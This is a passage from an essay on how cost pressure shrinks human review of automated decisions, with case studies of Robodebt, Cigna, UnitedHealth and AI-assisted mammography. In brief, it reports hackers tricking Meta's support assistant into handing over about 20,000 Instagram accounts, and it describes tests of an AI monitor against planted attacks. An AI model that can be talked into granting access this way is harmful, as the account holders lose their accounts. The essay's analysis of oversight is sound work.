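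The Polish case offers some support for both sides. Outside institutions, not the clerks, ended the profiling system. The Panoptykon Foundation went to court to get the questions and scoring rules published, the national audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the constitutional court. But this took about five years, and the constitutional court objected to where the rules were written down. A review before the launch could have raised the more important questions in 2014.

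Even that might not have been enough. In 2015, after parliament had passed the law and the system was running, the ministry changed the scoring to put more people in profile II. It did not announce the change, though it estimated in its own documents that the classification of more than a tenth of unemployed people, hundreds of thousands in all, would be affected. Institutional oversight has to cover changes like this one as well as the original decision to adopt a system.

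## How cost pressure widens what counts as routine

The Polish ministry changed its scoring because it wanted to distribute help differently. Organisations can also widen the routine category because review costs money. Under the threshold rule, the system keeps a case if its chance of error is at most c/L + h (the cost of a review over the cost of an error, plus the reviewer's error rate). In the earlier example, this was 10/200 + 0.04, or 9%. Each of these changes raises it to 14% by itself:

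| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| A review costs $20 instead of $10 | 20/200 + 0.04 = 14% |
| The organisation counts only $100 of the harm, because other people bear the rest | 10/100 + 0.04 = 14% |
| Reviewers get 9% of cases wrong instead of 4% | 10/200 + 0.09 = 14% |

In that example of 10,000 cases, after the move the system decides the 1,500 on which it has a 10% chance of error, and people review only the 500 riskiest. At the original costs, review spending falls from $20,000 to $5,000. Expected errors rise from 160 to 250, and the 90 extra errors cause $18,000 of harm. The change loses $3,000 overall, but a manager who answers only for the review budget sees a $15,000 saving.

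Whether 14% is the right threshold depends on which change produced it. If a review really costs $20, checking the 1,500 cases costs $30,000 and prevents $18,000 of harm, so under the rule the reviews should stop. The 90 people who would then get a wrong decision may not agree that the cost of a review justifies it.

If the organisation counts only half the harm, it gains $6,000 on its own books while other people lose $9,000. This can happen without bad faith. A benefits agency that wrongly stops a payment will record the money it later pays back, but not the claimant's overdraft charges or missed rent.

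The third change is the most troubling because the organisation can cause it. Reviewers who get 9% of cases wrong would make 135 errors on the 1,500 cases, compared with the system's 150. Paying $15,000 to prevent 15 errors is poor value, so it makes sense under the rule not to send these cases to these reviewers. But they may make so many errors because the organisation cut their training or their time. If so, the rule reduces human review because the organisation had already weakened it.

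Comparing the existing reviewers with the system leaves out the option of better reviewers. With a reviewer error rate of 9% and the threshold at 14%, expected errors are 275 and the total cost is $60,000. With a reviewer error rate of 4% and the threshold at 9%, the total was $52,000. The organisation could therefore spend up to $8,000 per 10,000 cases on keeping its reviewers good without raising its total cost.

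Making reviews cheaper can have the same effect. If the organisation halves the time per case, c falls to $5. But if hurried reviewers get 9% of cases wrong, the threshold rises to 11.5% (5/200 + 0.09), and the 1,500 cases are again no longer worth reviewing.

### The argument for drift

These calculations explain a single move. The argument for drift has to explain why an organisation would keep moving the line in the same direction without checking the errors that result:

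1. The savings from reviewing fewer cases are visible and immediate.
2. The harms are dispersed and late.
3. Cases that nobody reviews produce few recorded errors.
4. The organisation reads this silence as success.
5. Each new line becomes the baseline for the next.

The first premise is the safest, since the $15,000 disappears from the next budget report. The second is often true of claims and permits. In the example, the 90 extra errors affect fewer than one person in 100 and cost $200 each, and some of those affected will take months to find out. The second premise is much less true of robotaxis, because one that blocks a junction can be on the news the same day. Drift should therefore be weaker where mistakes are conspicuous or where the people harmed have good lawyers.

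The third premise means that an organisation's records can improve as its decisions get worse. Suppose the software drafts an answer for the 1,500 cases while people still review them. It gets 150 wrong, and reviewers correct most of these, which leaves a record. After the move to 14%, the software makes the same 150 mistakes, but the organisation learns of them only if somebody complains. If one in ten of the people affected complains, the organisation records 15 mistakes.

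The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the fourth premise in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Hot gas could escape past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules, but the archives showed that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures. After each flight, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to treat the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her as writing that engineers and managers together defined the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

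The shuttles' 24 safe returns before *Challenger*'s last launch were weak evidence that the shuttles were safe. Even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, 24 safe returns in a row would happen about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴).

Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised NASA against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them on a morning when it was 36°F. According to AHRQ (2005), the US government's agency for healthcare quality, Vaughan also found a culture in which people minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. An organisation that automates claims may not have such results at all, because nobody inspects finished claims the way engineers inspected returned boosters.

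Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily prevent it. Vaughan published her book in 1996. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on its way home. The investigators' report contained findings similar to those about *Challenger*.

Under the fifth premise, a series of small steps can add up to one that nobody would have approved. Suppose a board accepts any change that adds no more than 10% to the previous year's errors. Five such changes can take 160 errors to about 258, which is more than the single jump to 250. In interviews with Anthropic, many of its own engineers described starting with simple tasks and gradually delegating more complex ones to its Claude models. They still kept most decisions about design and taste for themselves, but delegated more of them as the models improved. This is drift only if the engineers' trust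 grew faster than the models' reliability, which the interviews do not establish.

### Rasmussen's boundary

The industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a general version of this argument in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and accidents. Managers push work away from economic failure and staff look for ways to avoid an unacceptable workload, so everyday practice tends to move towards the accident boundary.

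Extra safeguards do not necessarily stop this. When a system has several defences, breaking one has no immediate visible effect because the others still hold. Rasmussen concluded that when cost pressure dominates, such defences are likely to weaken over time. He analysed the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of the shipping company had each cut costs in their own part of the work, such as passenger numbers, loading or schedules, without being able to see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up.

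An office that decides claims can weaken its safeguards in the same way. The operations team reviews fewer cases because claimants can appeal. The appeals team loses staff because few people appeal. The audit team then samples fewer decisions because there are few complaints. Each choice is reasonable if the other two safeguards work, but none of the teams has checked whether they do.

Rasmussen and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which seriously limits what their cases can prove. They describe how an organisation can drift into an accident, but not how many organisations under the same pressure stay well away from one.

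### Whether competition makes it worse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand substantial control to AI, and possibly to become uncompetitive. Their main worry is that people will eventually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, but two of the incentives they describe affect the threshold directly. Employing people brings payroll taxes and workplace rules that mostly don't apply to software, which makes human review relatively expensive. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This could raise *h* years before the software is ready.

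But competition rewards only some cuts in oversight. In the example, a company that paid for all the harm it caused would lose $3,000 by moving to 14%, and a rival that stayed at 9% would have lower costs. The move pays only if somebody else bears much of the harm, or if the errors surface after the careful rival has gone out of business. Competitive pressure is therefore most dangerous when some of the harm goes uncounted. A public agency has no rivals, but a fixed budget can push it in the same direction.

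In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and neglect the ways people push back. The objection has some merit, since HMRC restored its wage check, and a campaign group, auditors and a court together ended the Polish profiling system. But people have to notice a problem before they can resist it, and dispersed harm and missing records make that harder. The Polish system ran for about five years. Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat drift as inevitable, but it doesn't show that drift will correct itself quickly.

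### Who reviews the extra work

The best recent measurements of review under pressure come from software development. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many code changes within a year, with the help of AI. The company came close to the target in the tenth month.

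The number of changes per reviewer also roughly doubled, and the added changes were larger. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

When engineers make more changes, the fall in the percentage reviewed understates the growth in unreviewed changes. At the old rate, 11 of an engineer's 100 changes went in without human review. If the engineer now makes 200 changes and people review 68% of them, 64 go in without it. That is almost six times as many, even though people review more changes than before (136 rather than 89).

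A rise in volume can widen the routine category in this way even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose the organisation in the main example has enough staff for 2,000 reviews, and its caseload doubles to 20,000 with the same mix of risk. Reviewers can cover all 1,000 of the riskiest cases but only 1,000 of the 3,000 in the middle risk group. The expected number of errors is then 440, compared with 320 if the number of staff had also doubled.

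The quality figures at He and colleagues' company are somewhat reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes made after a change went in. Perhaps human review had been catching little, or the AI reviewers replaced it successfully. These figures are better evidence than a lack of complaints would be, because people usually notice a broken program whether or not anyone reviewed it. But with twice the volume of changes, a flat rate means about twice as many faulty ones. The figures also would not reveal a security hole that nobody has found yet, or a team that no longer understands its own code.

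In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. Code from automated accounts received far fewer of these comments per line. Better code may need fewer comments. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. They report Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, where "led" means that a person supervises the work and approves the results but does not have to understand them.

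Some companies have stopped reviewing code as a matter of principle. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This rule treats every change as routine. It is also unusually open, because customers and critics can challenge a written rule more easily than a reviewer who has gradually stopped reading the code.

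Social media companies are cutting review staff as well. In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That percentage covers only videos TikTok removed, so it doesn't measure how many harmful videos stayed up. The remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months. If TikTok dismissed every moderator and left those videos online, automated detection would account for 100% of removals without having improved.

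Meta's timetable for moving content moderation to AI seems to have shortened. In March, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI moderation "over the next few years", once the systems consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that AI was handling half of the company's content review by June and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The plan may be narrower than that headline, since The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) says the target covers specific content formats.

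Meta's systems may have met the March condition by June. But a performance condition can conflict with a deadline, and staff who must reach 90% by December have a strong reason to decide that the systems are good enough.

### When widening is right

Much of this widening may be justified, because systems improve and a threshold that made sense for last year's software can waste people's time on this year's. If the system's chance of error on the 1,500 middle cases fell from 10% to 3%, it would make fewer errors on them than the reviewers do. Automating them would then cut total errors from 160 to 145 and still save $15,000.

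Human review can also be so poor that little is lost by dropping it. In Anthropic's test, an automated check stopped more than six times as many planted dangerous commands as people did. Meta reports that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Both companies wanted to use the systems they were assessing, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

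Review can also harm people by delaying decisions. Suppose each review makes an applicant wait for a benefit, and the wait costs that person $10. Counting this loss raises c from $10 to $20 and the threshold to 14%, even though the organisation saves nothing extra. Leaving out other people's losses can therefore lead to too much review as well as too little. An organisation that blames delay on human review should also check whether it has hired enough reviewers, since the same budget cuts may have caused the wait.

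Refusing to widen what counts as routine may not preserve oversight. The software company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated check because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Rasmussen likewise thought that in factories, working close to a known boundary might be safer than demanding an excessive margin, which was likely to erode unpredictably under pressure.

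This objection defeats any general presumption that more human review is safer, but the argument about drift still holds because each point in the objection depends on a fact that somebody can check, such as the system's error rate on those cases or the consequences of a delay. An organisation that has not checked is relying on an improvement in its system that may not have happened.

### Telling the two apart

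Since justified widening and drift both reduce the number of reviews, the difference has to come from how the organisation reached its decision:

| Question | Suggests justified widening | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Measured errors, or the real cost of a review | A budget, a backlog or a deadline |
| Which cases did somebody check first? | The ones about to become routine | All automated cases together, or none |
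| Whose losses are in the calculation? | Everyone's, including losses from delay | The organisation's |
| Why are the reviewers no better than the system? | They have enough time and training and still make as many mistakes | They lack time or training |
| What is the comparison? | The original line and its error rate | Last year's line |
| What would move the line back? | An error rate chosen in advance | Nothing in particular |

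It matters which cases are checked because an average can hide a high error rate in some of them. After the move to 14%, the system gets 2.4% of its automated cases wrong overall, but 10% of those that have just become routine.

Anthropic's change of default does fairly well on these questions. Before making the switch, the company compared its automated check with people on the same commands. It also hired an outside firm, Apollo Research, which withheld a set of simulated attacks from Anthropic. The improved check caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed. The human side of the comparison is the weak point, because the testers were not protecting their own projects.

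HMRC did badly because it dropped the early wage check to suit its temporary staff, even though its own pilot had produced evidence for keeping it. The software company with the doubling target falls in between. Its rate of reversed changes stayed flat, which is real evidence, but people had already stopped reviewing many of the changes by the time that evidence came in.

A change can fail every one of these tests and still turn out well, through luck or managers' good instincts. The tests identify where an organisation has widened what counts as routine without anyone showing that this is acceptable. Someone has to look at the cases to find out whether it does harm.

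### Auditing the cases nobody sees

The most direct safeguard is to pick finished automated cases at random and have people decide them again. If they find no errors in 299 cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce no errors in 299 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

A sample with an error in it does not prove that the system is bad. A system that is wrong in only 0.5% of cases would pass this test about 22% of the time, so most systems that good would fail. Checking 473 cases and allowing one error gives the same 95% confidence and fails fewer good systems. But the organisation has to choose the sample size before it starts, or it will be tempted to keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

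The sample should come from the cases that have just become routine. In the example, a random 299 of the 9,500 automated cases would include only about 47 of the 1,500 newly routine ones. A random 299 of the 8,000 easy cases would include only about four from a group of 100, so finding problems in a group that small requires complaints and targeted checks.

Because auditors make mistakes too, two people should decide each case separately and then resolve any disagreements. At $20 a case, auditing 299 cases costs $5,980, or about 40% of the $15,000 that the organisation saved by widening the category. The organisation can afford this, but it makes the saving much smaller. An audit that keeps finding nothing is also an obvious target for cuts, as in premise 4.

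An audit does little good if nobody has to act on it. Bodkin and colleagues propose binding audits for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team understood an important part, that work would stop until somebody did, and repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything. The proposal is untested, and it would measure people's understanding rather than the accuracy of their decisions. A claims office could still use the same structure. If the error rate for a type of case exceeded a set limit, those cases would automatically go back to reviewers, without anyone having to win an argument about the budget first.

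### Control over the line itself

Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near it. For automated decisions, this means recording every change to the threshold, including who approved it, what evidence they had, how many extra errors they expected and when somebody would check. Nobody told HMRC's board about the loss of the wage check, so the board could not object.

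More cases can count as routine even if the threshold stays at 9%, because a software update can make the system underestimate its own risk. Recording changes to the threshold is therefore not enough. Any significant fall in the share of cases that people review should also need approval, whatever the cause. Approvers may also become tired from reviewing, so it is better to group small changes and compare them with the original boundary for routine cases.

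Banks already keep records of this kind for the models they use, such as those that estimate credit risk. The systems whose boundaries are moving fastest are generative and agentic AI. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that American regulators left these systems out of their revised 2026 guidance on bank models as too new and fast-changing.

Another approach is to reserve some decisions for people regardless of the threshold rule. Finland does this with refusals of residence permits, and Meta says people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts and in reports to the police. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Cost pressure cannot gradually shift reserved decisions to automation, because they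 don't depend on an adjustable threshold.

Cost pressure can still make human review ineffective if the reviewer gets less and less time for each case. The organisation also has to reserve the right decisions for people. Meta had its AI support assistant help people get back into their accounts, which looks like ordinary customer service. Hackers then tricked the assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, Hutchinson reports.

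Liability makes an organisation account for harm it would otherwise ignore. If it has to compensate everyone it hurts, the missing $100 goes back into L and the threshold returns to 9%. But if only one injured person in five claims successfully, L rises from $100 to just $120 and the threshold is 12.3%, which still leaves the 1,500 cases with the system. More than two thirds would have to claim successfully before the organisation had a financial reason to review those cases. Higher damages could make up for the missing claims, but at one successful claim in five, they would have to be five times the loss. Liability can also backfire. An organisation that fears lawsuits may avoid audits because they create evidence, or add a token reviewer to take the blame.

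The last safeguard is to take the review budget away from the department that benefits from cutting it. An operations manager who cannot keep the $15,000 has less reason to want the higher threshold. Data & Society (2026), an American research institute, recommends that organisations assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise that make it work, and time and training cost money every year. But a separate review department that answers only for errors in cases it did not review will ask for more cases than it can usefully handle, and in the example reviewing everything produced 400 errors. The department should answer for total errors and waiting times.

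The review budget also has to grow with the number of cases. If cases double from 10,000 to 20,000, a fixed budget for 2,000 reviews covers 10% of them instead of 20%. If the organisation instead funds reviews for a set share of cases, a manager who wants to halve that share has to request the cut.

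## Four cases in which the line moved or held

An Australian agency replaced officers' checks of welfare payments with an automated calculation. American health insurers reportedly gave doctors seconds to confirm that a claim should be refused. Researchers in Sweden tested whether one radiologist, rather than two, was enough for most mammograms, and aircraft manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the middle of long flights. Human attention was expensive or scarce in all four cases, but the results differed greatly. To explain why, this section compares who drew the line between routine and complex cases, how many decisions reached a person and how long that person had for each, what evidence supported moving the line, who benefited, who was harmed by errors, and what stopped or confirmed the change.

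### Robodebt: from 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. Employers report each worker's pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had long compared the two records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay details. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme gives this account in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

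The Australian scheme known as Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 289,000 a year, more than 14 times what officers had handled. DHS wrote to recipients, telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then calculated the benefit due on that income and raised a debt for the difference, with a 10% penalty.

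DHS wanted letter recipients to contact its staff as little as possible, because the savings depended on limiting that contact. It deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters, much as the Dutch traffic fines agency had done with its penalty notices. After the full launch in September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

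### How averaging created a debt

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, so spreading their earnings evenly across fortnights gives the right answer only if those earnings were steady. Suppose a single woman without children earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reported that she was earning nothing.

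Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments* gives the rates for late 2016. The full benefit was A$528.70 a fortnight. The first A$104 of earnings made no difference, each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above that reduced it by 60 cents. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, which reduces the benefit by A$522.60 (150 × 0.5 + 746 × 0.6). Leaving out supplements and credits, the two calculations compare as follows:

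| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$528.70 | A$6.10 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,873.10 | A$79.30 |

The software would calculate that DHS had overpaid her by A$6,793.80. With the penalty, she would owe A$7,473.18, although she had reported everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

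Her pattern of work was ordinary for people on these benefits. Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy. Among recipients who had any income, under 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. The software's central assumption, that income was stable, was therefore wrong for at least nine in ten of these recipients, although variation did not always produce a false debt and some people really had been overpaid.

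One of them was Deanna Amato, who had received a student benefit. DHS sent eight letters to an address she had left and got no reply. It then raised a debt of A$2,754 and took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), DHS asked her former employer and her bank for the actual figures only after she went to court. It then found that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

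### The evidence that DHS had

DHS officials designed the scheme, and a cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

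The forecast of savings also had a statistical flaw, because it treated hundreds of thousands of unreviewed discrepancies as unpaid debts. Officers had already taken the 20,000 files from each year that they judged most worth checking, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money.

DHS ran pilots in 2015. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact, so the software would probably have to average the earnings of most of the rest. DHS went ahead without properly evaluating the results. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

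The online system also still needed people. DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, so it paid for human attention after the debts had gone out, when it could have done so before.

### Why it took three years to stop

Robodebt only partly fits the argument for drift, because the line moved all at once and the errors were visible. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, set aside debts because averaging a person's income could not by itself prove that they owed money. The Department of Human Services corrected those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal's first-level decisions were easier to ignore because it did not publish them.

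The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers quoted that report for the next two years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a senior official at the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and a DHS official had intentionally misled Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal in 2015. The commission found that both officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people. It did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

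Officials who deliberately concealed legal advice against the scheme are a different problem from a manager who sees only the review budget, and better error statistics would not have stopped them. The scheme ended because two women, one of them Amato, took it to the Federal Court, where the government would have had to defend averaging in public. The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped raising debts on that basis alone.

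### What it cost

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost A$971 million in total and saved A$406 million, according to figures the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net loss of A$565 million does not include the harm to recipients. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

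That estimate dates from 2023. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second class-action settlement of A$475 million, on top of about A$112 million the government distributed in 2022. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who want an individual assessment of their losses should expect the first payments in mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

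The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a public body with the power to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most. DHS did not tell recipients who got a debt notice how it had calculated the amount, but anyone who knew the benefit system and saw the rules could have seen what was wrong with dividing a year's pay by 26.

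### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor employed by the insurer to review the claim first. Former executives told the news organisation ProPublica that processing each denial could cost a few hundred dollars. The insurer Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests without reviewing the claims.

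Cigna drew up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and its PxDx software (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") picked out claims that did not match. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

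The records include Cigna's reasoning about one addition to the list. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review. It estimated that adding the test would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Nobody would open the file under either policy, but once Cigna denied the mismatches, the cost of mistakes shifted from Cigna, which had been paying for unnecessary tests, to patients whose claims were wrongly denied.

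Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. If 5% of those 17,800 patients had appealed and all of them had won, Cigna would have paid 890 claims and still kept $2.28 million of the $2.4 million. Cigna could therefore tell almost nothing from its savings about whether its list was any good, because they would have been nearly as large even if every denial was wrong.

None of this proves that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. He may be right about most of the claims. The case of Nick van Terheyden, the patient in ProPublica's report, shows how the list could fail. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and when he appealed,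 it replied that his records showed no previous deficiency. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

### What Cigna disputes and what courts have decided

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that reviews never prevent care because they take place after treatment. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* "categorically" disagreed with the description of the process. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm. Whether it is one has little bearing on the complaint that doctors signed denials without reading the files.

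A Republican committee chair in Congress wrote to Cigna to ask about its appeals, noting that about 80% of challenges to another type of Cigna denial succeeded, according to ProPublica. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that figure can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, and certainly not for PxDx.

No court has yet ruled on whether Cigna's doctors reviewed these insurance claims properly. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the legal claims in a proposed class action and let others proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the surviving legal claims rest on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks only whether it would amount to a legal wrong. The parties'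 *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still exchanging evidence in August 2026 and that Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

Cigna's doctors did open files for other kinds of decision, but they had time targets for those too. A report reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' campaign group, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 with targets of four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half for deciding on a hospital discharge. Day, a former Cigna employee, recalled medical directors complaining that they could not do a good job in four minutes.

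### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

In the dispute over UnitedHealth, another large insurer, staff allegedly had a file to review but little freedom to depart from a forecast. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families claim that the company used the program to deny cover in breach of their insurance agreements, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The patients had private Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health insurance for older people.

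The most specific allegation comes from the health news site STAT. As InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises it, internal documents showed that managers wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

If staff did work to that target, it would have been unsafe even with an accurate program. Suppose the program correctly predicts an average of 20 days for a group of patients, half of whom need more than 20 and half fewer. Holding everyone to 20 days would end care too early for nearly half of them. Staff are useful because they can see whether a particular patient needs more or less time, but the alleged target would have stopped them from acting on what they saw.

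UnitedHealth denies that the program made the decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that staff decide on cover by applying Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into stages, and in a separate order in March 2026 told the company to hand over a wide range of documents about how it handled claims. In August the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could add. The documents may show how often staff departed from the forecast and what happened to those who did, which would be much better evidence than either side's description of the tool.

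### American rules on who may say no

Lawmakers have responded mainly by specifying who must make a denial. Under federal rules that took effect in 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the individual patient's medical history and doctors' recommendations, and a physician or other suitably qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. The agency that runs Medicare has told insurers that they may use software to predict a length of stay but cannot end someone's care based on the prediction alone.

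States regulate many other plans. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further, requiring a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on another person's recommendation. These state laws generally do not apply to plans in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, even if an insurer administers the plan.

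Arizona's wording would rule out signing 50 denials at once. But none of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to publish how often their reviewers are wrong. An insurer could comply by having a doctor open each file for 20 seconds, and a patient would find this as hard to discover as van Terheyden did.

### Breast screening: one reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so screening was under pressure here too. The MASAI trial tested whether software could select which mammograms needed two readers.

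The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, so a person still looked at every image. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

The interim results showed 44% fewer readings. Ordinary screening takes two readings per woman, and the AI group averaged about 1.12, so nearly nine women in ten had a single reader. Screening also found 29% more cancers in the AI group. That was encouraging but not conclusive, because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and the count leaves out cancers that the readers missed.

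For that reason the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The final results appeared in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and the medical reference service epocrates report the main figures:

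| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

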